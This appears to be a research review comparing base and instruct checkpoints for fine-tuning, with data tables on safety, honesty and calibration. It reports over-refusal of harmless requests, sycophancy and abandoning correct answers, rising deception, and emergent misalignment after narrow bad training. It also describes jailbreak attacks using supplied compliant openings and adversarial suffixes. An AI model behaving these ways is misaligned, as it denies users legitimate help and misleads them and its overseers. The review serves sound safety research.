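A false refusal is a refusal of a harmless request, often because the request contains an alarming word. For example, "kill" is the normal word for stopping a running program, but when Si and colleagues asked their fine-tuned Llama-2-7B model "How can I kill a Python process?", it generated an apology and a statement that it couldn't help with illegal or harmful activities.

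XSTest measures this problem with 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and 200 harmful prompts for contrast. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful prompts and fail all the harmless ones, so the two scores need to be read together.

The 15 models refused between 11% and 36% of the harmless XSTest prompts and between 26% and 75% of those in OR-Bench-Hard, a more difficult set of harmless requests. In all seven model families, the largest version refused more of the OR-Bench-Hard requests than the smallest. For Llama 3.1, the rate was 47% at 8 billion parameters and 71% at 70 billion.

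Si and colleagues reduced false refusals by adding a short explanation before each refusal in the training data. With explanations generated by GPT-4, false refusals on XSTest fell to between 3% and 21%, and compliance with its harmful prompts rose by no more than three points. Training each base model on explanations it had generated itself also helped, though usually less. The Llama model now answered the question about the Python process, after first identifying it as a programming question.

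When only half of the safety examples had explanations, the model said that killing a Python process was generally not recommended and suggested restarting the computer if the problem continued. A test that checks only for stock refusal phrases could count this as a proper answer.

In Si and colleagues' results, the largest model in each family still refused more OR-Bench-Hard requests than the smallest, even with GPT-4's explanations. This gives little support to their conclusion that larger models benefit more from the explanations because they reason better.

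### Why stock apologies cause false refusals

A typical refusal contains an apology, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim separated the two. They rewrote the same 256 safety answers in several ways and fine-tuned the base checkpoints on each version, keeping everything else the same. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests answered on MaliciousInstruct, a set of direct harmful requests, and of harmless XSTest prompts refused:

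| Safety answers in the training data | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful answered | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless refused | Mistral-7B: harmful answered | Mistral-7B: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology only | 2 | 52 | 1 | 44 |
| Apology, then explanation | 2 | 61 | 0 | 51 |
| Explanation, then apology | 4 | 40 | 2 | 40 |
| Explanation only | 6 | 29 | 6 | 25 |
| Explanation that names the requested action | 5 | 20 | 8 | 17 |

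Training on the most common style of refusal, an apology followed by an explanation, caused the most false refusals. The Llama model trained on it refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The version trained on refusals with only the explanation gave instructions for the balloon, but it still warned against blowing up a house and didn't explain how.

But dropping the apology also increased compliance with harmful requests, by 4 points in Llama and 6 in Mistral. On the benchmarks with disguised requests, the explanation-only models did no worse than the others. A 6% compliance rate may be acceptable for a coding assistant, which will receive many questions about killing processes, whereas a public chatbot for teenagers might need the stricter version.

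Kim and Kim argue that a fixed opening encourages a shortcut. If every safety answer starts with the same words, the model can learn to produce those words whenever it sees a word like "kill" or "steal", regardless of the rest of the request. Two experiments support this. In one, Kim and Kim replaced the apology with "Thank you for asking!", which has nothing to do with refusing, and the Llama model still refused 56% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 29% when the explanations had no fixed opening. In the other, varying the apology across 15 wordings lowered false refusals from 61% to 45%.

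They also added the apology only to training answers whose requests contained one particular word. When that word was "shoot", the model's compliance with harmless requests containing it fell from 88% to 72%, while its compliance with requests containing the other words mostly stayed the same. When the word was "money", compliance with the money questions fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the apology was attached to any of the other four words. Only about six points of the drop, or three questions in a set of 50, are therefore specific to "money". The effect is convincing for "shoot" and "steal" and weaker for the rest.

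False-refusal rates vary too much between studies for any one of them to serve as a general estimate. In Si and colleagues' study, Llama-3.1-8B refused 22% of the harmless XSTest prompts after training on plain refusals. In Kim and Kim's, it refused 61% after training on apologies that each came with an explanation. Safety examples made up 10% of the data in the first study and 20% in the second. Kim and Kim also counted partial or overly cautious answers as refusals, and the two studies used different training templates and graders. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

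Both studies used Alpaca for the ordinary examples, so neither shows what happens when those examples come from a single field. A medical model will receive many legitimate questions about overdoses and poisons. Including some of these questions, with proper answers, in the fine-tuning data alongside the refusals would be sensible.

### Safety training during pretraining

The developer of a base model can also build in safety during pretraining, and anyone who starts from that checkpoint would inherit the result. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They split each document into segments of at most 100 words and used a small classifier to assess each one. After each segment, they inserted a short note marking the text so far as safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, naming the kind of harm.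 They followed each unsafe label with the end-of-document token, so the model learned to stop there.

They then tested the base checkpoints, before any SFT, on harmful requests rewritten as text to continue. The model with ordinary pretraining gave harmful completions 9.89% of the time. The rate fell to 2.92% with the safety notes, and to 1.01% when the notes also contained a hint about what should come next. These models learned something closer to interrupting themselves than to refusing, since they may write part of a harmful answer before they stop.

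Unfortunately, this protection doesn't survive ordinary fine-tuning. Li and colleagues gave models with and without the notes in pretraining the same SFT on a general instruction collection that includes safety data. They also tried adding the notes to the SFT answers. The table gives the percentage of responses that went along with harmful requests under two kinds of attack. In the first, the attacker supplies the opening words of a compliant answer, and in the second, the attacker adds a string of text chosen by an automated search:

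| Where the safety notes appeared | Opening words supplied | Added string (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2 | 35.7 |
| Pretraining only | 65.5 | 60.2 |
| SFT only | 17.7 | 7.4 |
| Pretraining and SFT | 7.5 | 1.6 |

A model with safety notes only in its pretraining data was no safer than one trained without any notes, and it was considerably less safe against the second attack. Li and colleagues attribute this to the difference between pretraining and SFT data. A developer who fine-tunes such a base checkpoint on ordinary domain examples should therefore expect little protection against attacks like these. To get more, the developer would have to write the fine-tuning answers in the same format, with a safety note after each segment.

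The third row may be more useful in practice because it doesn't require a special base checkpoint. Adding the notes during SFT of an ordinary base model gave most of the benefit.

Even the model with notes at both stages lost some protection when Li and colleagues trained it further on GSM8K. Its compliance with direct harmful requests stayed at 0% when they mixed about 30 of the original SFT examples into the data and changed the chat template so that every answer began with a safety note. Without these two measures, compliance rose to 20.75%. For the version with hints, which had the best score as a base checkpoint, it rose from 0% to 33.5%. A low rate of harmful completions in the base checkpoint evidently does not reliably predict how a fine-tuned model will behave.

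The more common approach is to remove harmful text from the pretraining data or rewrite it. To test whether this is enough, Li and colleagues trained models on invented drugs and effects. They removed every text that named a drug as the way to cause a particular harmful effect, but kept texts about side effects. After SFT, the model refused direct requests for harmful drugs. After further fine-tuning on harmless examples, it answered 43.2% of those requests, because it could infer the drugs from their side effects. Removing the texts about side effects as well brought this close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%. The models were tiny and the facts invented, so the exact figures won't carry over to real medicine. But developers of medical models face the same dilemma, because their models need information about what is dangerous.

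Models given safety training during pretraining can also refuse harmless requests. Li and colleagues tested SafeLM, which they describe as the only publicly available safety-pretrained model. It refused to write a diaper advertisement in JSON, saying it couldn't promote products for children. SafeLM also went through post-training, so these refusals may not come from pretraining.

### Base and instruct checkpoints on the same data

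No published study seems to have fine-tuned the base and instruct checkpoints of the same model on the same domain data and compared their refusals. A developer choosing between the two checkpoints needs that comparison.

The nearest substitute comes from Si and colleagues, who tested the official chat versions of five of their base models on XSTest. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts answered, followed by the percentage of harmless prompts refused:

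| Model | Official chat version | Base with plain refusals | Base with GPT-4's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0 / 52 | 10 / 26 | 12 / 21 |
| Gemma 7B | 2 / 48 | 2 / 29 | 2 / 10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0 / 16 | 2 / 26 | 3 / 8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 / 14 | 2 / 21 | 3 / 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 / 13 | 1 / 22 | 2 / 8 |

The comparison isn't matched, because the chat models had no further training and received a system prompt telling them to be helpful and safe, while the base models used Alpaca's template. Still, it shows that 200 well-written safety examples can bring a 7- or 8-billion-parameter base model close to the official chat version on direct harmful requests, with fewer false refusals. The Llama base models trained on plain refusals rejected more harmless prompts than Meta's chat versions did. The Gemma chat versions rejected far more harmless prompts than either kind of fine-tuned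 base model.

If the domain data contains no safety examples, the instruct checkpoint is probably the safer starting point for narrow, exam-like tasks. Most instruct checkpoints kept their refusals after training on GSM8K or MedQA, whereas a base checkpoint would start with only the refusals it learned in pretraining. If the data consists of open-ended requests, the instruct checkpoint may lose so many refusals that it is only slightly safer than the base checkpoint.

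If the fine-tuning data includes safety examples, the effect of the starting checkpoint on refusals is harder to predict. Guo and colleagues needed only ten such examples to restore an instruct checkpoint's refusals, so models built from either checkpoint might end up refusing nearly all direct harmful requests. The more important difference could then be how often they refuse harmless ones. A developer who starts from the base checkpoint has more control over these false refusals, because no earlier refusal training shapes the result, but also has to write the safety examples and test for both false refusals and compliance with harmful requests.

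## Does the starting point affect honesty?

The starting point probably affects some kinds of honesty more than others. Post-trained checkpoints agree with a user's opinions more readily than base checkpoints do, and in one careful comparison they were also much quicker to drop a correct answer when the user objected. Whether a specialized model repeats falsehoods or invents facts depends heavily on the fine-tuning data and the learning rate. It is unknown how much the starting checkpoint also matters, because none of the studies below fine-tunes both checkpoints of a model on the same domain data and then compares their honesty.

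Researchers measure several parts of honesty separately. A chatbot that answers questions about medicines might repeat a popular myth, invent a dose, guess when it should say "I don't know", or agree with a patient who is wrong. A model that avoids one of these failures can still be prone to another.

### Common falsehoods and invented answers

TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. In the multiple-choice version, the model has to prefer the true answer to popular false ones. HaluEval tests for hallucination, the invention of facts. In the version used below, the model sees a question, a correct answer and an invented answer, and has to pick out the invented one. This doesn't measure how often the model invents facts itself.

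In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 base and post-trained checkpoints with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Post-training changed accuracy on TruthfulQA by up to 17 points, compared with a few points on MMLU. A base checkpoint and its instruction-tuned version can therefore have quite different TruthfulQA scores before any specialized fine-tuning, even though Du and colleagues found that they represent truth internally in much the same way.

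*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* measured what fine-tuning then does to both scores. It also introduced FINCH, a method that lowers the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, whenever the loss is high. The experiments trained Qwen3-4B on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, on undergraduate chemistry questions, and on instructions in Galician, a language with little pretraining text. In this table, the last two columns show the change from the original model in percentage points:

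| Task and method | Task score | TruthfulQA | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authors, standard SFT | 83.5 | −13.9 | −9.8 |
| Invented authors, LoRA | 82.3 | −16.4 | −4.3 |
| Invented authors, FINCH | 83.3 | −2.6 | +3.3 |
| Chemistry, standard SFT | 62.5 | −5.9 | −15.3 |
| Chemistry, LoRA | 51.7 | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| Chemistry, FINCH | 65.0 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| Galician, standard SFT | 89.0 | −7.8 | −18.8 |
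| Galician, LoRA | 90.5 | −10.7 | −8.2 |
| Galician, FINCH | 90.0 | −4.0 | +6.7 |

The original model scored 53.5 on the author questions and 29.2 on chemistry. The Galician score measures how often a judge preferred the fine-tuned model's Galician to the original's, so the original scores 50.

FINCH learned each task about as well as standard SFT did and lost much less honesty. LoRA lowered TruthfulQA scores even more than standard SFT did on the author questions. The Galician results for standard SFT are less certain because another method, FLOW, has identical figures on every reliability measure, so one row may be a copy of the other.

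All these honesty results come from an instruction-tuned checkpoint, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, although the paper calls it "pretrained" and labels its scores "Base". They therefore show how much honesty a model can lose when fine-tuning starts from an instruct checkpoint, but not whether starting from a base checkpoint would leave it more or less honest.

### How FINCH limits forgetting

FINCH rests on a bound on how much one training step can damage old abilities. Let Lᵢ be the loss on the examples in step i, and ηᵢ the learning rate. Under standard smoothness conditions, the rise in loss on old tasks during that step is at most

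C₁ηᵢ√Lᵢ + C₂ηᵢ²Lᵢ

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The gradient, which tells the training procedure how to change the weights, can be no larger than a constant times √Lᵢ. Each step moves the weights by the learning rate times the gradient, and a small movement can change old predictions only a little.

With a fixed learning rate, the bound is loosest at the start of fine-tuning, when the model predicts the new data badly. FINCH keeps the main term constant by setting

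ηᵢ = κ / √Lᵢ

where κ sets the overall pace. The learning rate at a loss of 4 is half the rate at a loss of 1. In practice, the software uses a running average of recent losses and caps the rate at 0.00005.

Other methods reduce forgetting by ignoring the tokens that are hardest for the model to predict, but in new factual material those tokens are often the names and facts it has to learn. One such method, STM, kept the TruthfulQA score within 0.7 points of the original but scored only 53.8 on the author questions, so the model had learned almost nothing. FINCH keeps every token in the loss and takes smaller steps when the loss is high.

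A small fixed learning rate didn't work as well as FINCH. It reached only 65.8 on the author questions and lowered the average of four general tests by 1.5 points, while FINCH raised that average by 0.1. Across three tasks and two models (the second was Llama-3-8B), these averages fell by a total of 61.9 points with standard SFT and 3.9 with FINCH.

The experiments are better evidence for FINCH than the proof. The proof assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, which rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients, so a high loss doesn't produce a large step in the way the proof describes. The proof also gives only an upper bound on forgetting, and the actual amount could be much lower.

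### Teaching a model new facts

Fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know can make it wrong about facts it does know. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with short questions about entities in Wikipedia, such as the capital of a country. The researchers first asked the model each question several times, with different examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model was always right and as unknown if it was never right.

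Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested them on known facts held out of training. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on the held-out facts rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When they trained only on known facts, accuracy ended at 95.8%, so the drop came from the unknown facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

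The damage seems to come from interference between similar names. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the new entities had random codes for names, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. That counts against the idea that new facts use up the model's capacity. It also counts against the idea that the model learns to answer whether or not it knows the answer, because that habit shouldn't depend on what the names look like.

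Kaplan and colleagues found two ways to limit the damage. If the task needs no new facts, a developer can train only the attention layers. This preserved 93.1% accuracy on the held-out facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones. If the task does need new facts, self-distillation works better. The developer trains briefly on known facts, saves a copy of the model, and then adds a penalty whenever the model's token probabilities move away from the copy's:

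L = L(task) + λL(distance from the copy)

With this penalty, accuracy on held-out facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as without it. LoRA didn't come close to this result at any rank tested.

Other researchers have found the same problem. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites controlled studies in which unknown facts increased hallucination in short answers, long answers and general instruction data. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites work showing that hallucination rises with the share of new knowledge in the training data. In the FINCH experiments too, standard SFT lowered TruthfulQA scores most on the invented-authors task, although HaluEval scores fell further on the other two tasks.

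These results suggest that the risk is similar from either starting point, because the two checkpoints hold much the same knowledge, so a fact that is new to one will usually be new to the other. Starting from a base model may add to the risk because it often also requires general instruction data, which contains facts too. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 Alpaca examples, its accuracy on held-out facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. With self-distillation, accuracy rose to 85.2%, so this loss is avoidable.

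### Saying "I don't know"

Fine-tuning data in which every question has an answer doesn't train a model to decline to answer. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) found that SFT often leads models to make up plausible answers to questions beyond their knowledge. But after a model was fine-tuned on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, 60 training steps on honesty examples restored much of its lost tendency to decline. Its internal states still differed between questions within its knowledge and questions beyond it, just as fine-tuned models' internal states usually still differ between harmful and harmless requests.

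A developer may want a model to decline both questions that it can't answer and requests that are harmful. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, trained three instruct checkpoints to do both, one after the other, and found that the order makes a large difference. They measured answers on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and refusals of harmless requests on XSTest. All figures are percentages:

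| Model and training order | MMLU | TriviaQA right | TriviaQA wrong | TriviaQA declined | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 62.9 | 63.1 | 19.8 | 17.2 | 26.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, knowledge then safety | 61.8 | 57.5 | 12.0 | 30.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, safety then knowledge | 46.6 | 42.2 | 8.3 | 49.5 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 69.0 | 45.3 | 30.3 | 24.5 | 35.3 |
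| Qwen2.5-7B, knowledge then safety | 70.5 | 44.8 | 11.6 | 43.6 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safety then knowledge | 61.5 | 41.1 | 15.3 | 43.6 | 65.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, original | 71.2 | 68.2 | 19.6 | 12.2 | 82.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, knowledge then safety | 69.6 | 67.5 | 8.8 | 23.7 | 32.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, safety then knowledge | 60.3 | 43.6 | 11.5 | 44.9 | 84.2 |

Training on knowledge first and safety second replaced many wrong answers with "I don't know" with little loss of right ones. The reverse order made all three models refuse most harmless requests and lowered their MMLU scores. Mixing both kinds of data in a single run also eliminated many right answers. The Llama model trained this way got only 37.9% of the TriviaQA questions right.

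One likely reason is that the last stage has the most influence. The safety data was designed to teach necessary refusals and prevent unnecessary ones. On its own, it cut the Llama model's refusals of harmless requests to 12.4%, while the knowledge data alone raised them to 59.6%. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma still refused 79.6% of harmless requests after safety training alone. Oddly, the original Llama model refused every harmful request in XSTest but only 21% of those in AdvBench, so the AdvBench scores deserve little weight.

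Safety refusals and "I don't know" answers have similar representations inside the model. Son and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each and found that, at the layer where the two directions agreed most, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 would mean they were identical. Fine-tuning that weakens safety refusals might therefore weaken "I don't know" answers too, though Son and colleagues didn't test this.

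An instruction-tuned checkpoint already has some of this behaviour, since the three original models declined between 12% and 25% of the TriviaQA questions. Someone who starts from a base checkpoint will probably have to teach both kinds of refusal. Son and colleagues didn't train any base checkpoints, so which order works better for them is unknown.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong. Many researchers have blamed it on preference training, because people often prefer answers that agree with them. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this by testing three open models at each stage of training.

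They used three tests. SycEval challenges the model's correct answers with increasingly forceful rebuttals and counts how often it switches to a wrong one. The Perez test has a user state an opinion and then ask for the model's view, so 50% would be neutral. ELEPHANT measures whether the model's advice is too validating, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers in the base, SFT and final checkpoints:

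| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | 65.9 → 53.4 → 42.6 | 78.4 → 60.5 → 67.9 | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.7 |
| Perez | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.7 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 93.5 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.5 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 86.8 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 74.0 |

The base checkpoints were clearly less sycophantic on opinions and advice, and most of the increase in sycophancy had usually happened by the end of SFT. Starting from a base checkpoint avoids the developer's SFT, but the new fine-tuning data could have the same effect. Yang and colleagues scored the training datasets by how strongly they activated an internal direction associated with sycophancy. SFT datasets scored highest, often those with named characters and cheerful words such as "glad". Drier, more factual datasets scored lowest, which suggests that a set of technical answers would add less sycophancy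 than general chat. Yang and colleagues point out that these scores don't prove cause and effect.

SycEval shows the opposite pattern, with base checkpoints giving up correct answers more often than final checkpoints. Yao and colleagues found a different result when they separated two situations that other studies often combine.

In the first, the prompt contains a wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is B". Yao and colleagues measured the model's lead, which is how strongly it prefers its own answer a to the suggested answer b:

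lead = log p(a) − log p(b)

Suggesting answer b reduces the lead that the model's original answer has over b, and the model can switch to b only if the reduction is at least as large as the lead. Every base checkpoint already responded to such suggestions, and responded more to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Post-training made the lead of the models' first choice over their second roughly 2 to 20 times as large. The post-trained models therefore switched less often, even though suggestions reduced their lead by at least as much.

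In the second situation, the user responds to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base checkpoints that could do this test gave up at most about a fifth of their correct answers, except that Qwen2.5 gave up more on the questions where it was least certain. Post-trained checkpoints gave up more than half of their least certain correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones. When the user suggested a specific wrong answer instead, post-trained checkpoints switched to it 61% to 100% of the time.

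The two studies may disagree because they used different objections and scoring methods. The later SycEval rebuttals include arguments and citations, which the plain objection lacks. Yang and colleagues also had an AI judge grade free-form answers, and many base answers were malformed, whereas Yao and colleagues measured the probabilities of the answer letters directly. Results are mixed even with the plain objection, as Yao and colleagues cite earlier work in which small base models dropped their answers about half the time. It is reasonable to expect a base checkpoint to flatter less, but not to rely on it to defend a correct answer.

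Ordinary domain fine-tuning doesn't have to make a model more sycophantic. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight instruct models on good answers from a range of fields. The training was light, using LoRA and a single pass over the data. They found almost no change on average across eight kinds of bad behaviour, including sycophancy and hallucination. When they used bad answers to the same prompts instead, most of the models changed a great deal.

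### Emergent misalignment from each starting point

Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training examples to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning models on computer code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It didn't appear when the training code was secure, or when the prompts presented the flawed code as educational.

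Those two models had already gone through post-training, but emergent misalignment may not require it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues note in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that Betley and colleagues' 2026 *Nature* paper also reports signs of it in a pretrained model. If the effect does occur in pretrained models, it can't simply be the loss of post-training, because a base checkpoint hasn't had any.

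Most later work starts from instruct checkpoints. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 3 instruct models. Domingues and colleagues use "base model" to mean the instruct model before fine-tuning, so their results don't cover fine-tuning from a base checkpoint either.

In an indirect comparison, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 instruct models on bad examples and compared their answers with those of the pretrained model, which they did not fine-tune. If fine-tuning merely uncovered the pretrained model's behaviour, both should give harmful answers to the same questions. On two large question sets, the correlation between their harmlessness scores averaged only 0.30, and their average scores usually differed. This is weak evidence in either direction, because the pretrained model also received a different prompt format and followed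 instructions less well.

Changing the pretraining data doesn't seem to prevent fine-tuning from making a model misaligned. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) pretrained four models on different data, including one with extra text about well-behaved AI, and then post-trained them all. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports.

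### What predicts emergent misalignment

Zhang and colleagues found that broad misalignment usually grew as the model learned the bad examples better, as measured by its loss on the narrow training data. They tried several learning-rate schedules on risky financial advice, looking for a run that learned the advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere. On 320 questions about harm, no run scored more than about 2 points out of 100 better than a run with a higher loss.

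Zhang and colleagues also used a model's internal states before fine-tuning to predict how harmful its answers would be afterward. The states that a question produced in either the pretrained or the instruct model predicted 20–50% of the variation.

Some of their training data looks like what a developer might use. They made one dataset from the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions on a public forum and another from the most downvoted. Both datasets caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. This differs from Domingues and colleagues' experiments, where good answers had almost no effect, so a developer shouldn't assume that popular answers are harmless training data.

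Stopping fine-tuning early may help. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models usually learned the task before they became broadly misaligned. In most cases, an earlier checkpoint avoided both the misalignment and the loss of truthfulness while keeping over 90% of the task performance.

Researchers disagree about whether emergent misalignment is worse in larger models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity. Domingues and colleagues found large effects in much smaller models and no clear link with size. Their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so they couldn't have seen a change above 200 billion, but their results count against the idea that small models are safe.

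### Measuring the damage

Domingues and colleagues built EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight kinds of bad behaviour separately on questions outside the training field. For each behaviour, they compare the rate of bad answers before fine-tuning, r, with the rate afterwards, r′:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A model that went from 20% to 60% would score 0.5, because it moved halfway from its original rate to the worst possible one. The table gives the three behaviours closest to honesty and the overall score, averaged over 13 datasets of bad examples:

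| Instruct model | Hallucination | Sycophancy | Deception | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.730 | 0.438 | 0.641 | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.406 | 0.127 | 0.446 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.320 | 0.223 | 0.408 | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.200 | 0.116 | 0.587 | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.271 | 0.005 | 0.583 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.262 | 0.173 | 0.334 | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.425 | 0.079 |
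| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

Deception rose in every model, though the scale makes the increases look larger than they were. The original models already gave deceptive answers 46% to 70% of the time, so Gemma-4-31B's score of 0.425 means a rise of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points. Ministral's scores may partly reflect lost ability, since it also lost 6.7 points on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, possibly because its unusual architecture meant that LoRA reached the attention components of only 16 of its 64 layers. Each result comes from a single training run.

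Many earlier studies used only eight questions and reported one overall rate of misaligned answers. EMERGE shows that this rate can miss large changes in specific behaviours. Models trained on one set of bad mathematics answers scored zero on the eight questions, although their deception had risen by 0.31 on the EMERGE scale. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one behaviour.

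A fair comparison of base and instruct starts would need this kind of detail. The two kinds of checkpoint begin with different rates of sycophancy, and probably of other behaviours, so the final rates alone wouldn't show what fine-tuning had changed. Base checkpoints also produce more malformed answers, which a judge could mistake for dishonest ones.

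## Which starting point gives better-calibrated confidence?

Before fine-tuning, the base checkpoint is usually better calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it gives its answers are closer to how often those answers are right. Most of this advantage seems to disappear after standard fine-tuning on a narrow task, after which models built from either checkpoint give nearly every answer a probability close to 100%. Training methods designed to prevent this affect calibration much more than the choice of checkpoint does.

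### ECE and the Brier score

If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. For a multiple-choice question, confidence usually means the probability the model assigns to the letter of its answer. For a longer answer, it can be the average probability of its tokens. Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

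ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model sorts 100 customer complaints:

| Confidence bin | Cases | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 20 | 50% | 60% | 0.10 |
| 60–80% | 30 | 70% | 60% | 0.10 |
| Above 80% | 50 | 95% | 80% | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.125, or 12.5 points. The model is underconfident in the first bin and overconfident in the other two, but the gaps don't cancel because ECE averages their absolute values. Real studies usually use ten bins.

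A low ECE doesn't guarantee useful confidence scores. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% has an ECE of zero, but its scores can't help find the mistakes. The Brier score penalizes this. It is the average of (f − o)², where f is the confidence and o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model that always reports 70% would score 0.21, while a model that gave 100% to its right answers and 0% to its wrong ones would score 0.

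### Six base checkpoints and their instruct versions

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured how much of the loss of calibration comes from post-training and how much from the chat template. They tested six pairs of checkpoints on MMLU, running each instruct checkpoint both with and without its template. These are the ECE values:

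| Model | Base | Instruct, no template | Instruct, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points and ECE by 13.1. The template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 of ECE. Most of the increase in ECE therefore comes from the change to the weights, and a developer can't avoid it by leaving out the template. The increase ranged from about 2 points in the larger Llama model to 32 in the smaller Gemma.

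With its template, Gemma 3 4B answered 58.1% of the questions correctly. At that accuracy, a model that was completely certain of every answer would have an ECE of 0.419. Gemma's ECE was almost exactly that, so its confidence must have been close to 100% whether it was right or wrong. This assumes the ECE covers only the model's top answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe scoring all four options, but complete certainty would then give an ECE of only about 0.21.

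*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) found the same pattern in three other pairs of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In all nine comparisons, the instruct checkpoint's answer probabilities had a higher ECE than the base checkpoint's. For Mistral 7B on MMLU, ECE rose from 1.2 to 22.3 points, with almost no change in accuracy.

The base checkpoint's advantage may not extend to models that reason before answering. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that nearly all base models, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered directly. When the same models worked through mathematics problems step by step, they were poorly calibrated and usually underconfident.

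Calibration depends on the confidence measure too. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) also found that instruction tuning worsened calibration on many measures. But on one of its datasets, every model had an ECE of roughly 0.1 or less on at least one measure. A developer with an overconfident instruct checkpoint may therefore be able to get better-calibrated confidence from the same model by using a different measure.

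### Asking the model how sure it is

Base checkpoints are much less well calibrated when they have to state their confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four options as the answer in turn and asked for a confidence percentage. ECE averaged 0.39 for the base checkpoints and 0.61 for the instruct checkpoints with their templates.

Proskurina and colleagues, by contrast, found that stated confidence was better calibrated in the instruct checkpoint in six of their nine comparisons. The results probably differ because Proskurina's models rated only the answer they had chosen, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked about the three wrong options. Including those options heavily penalizes a model that rates everything highly.

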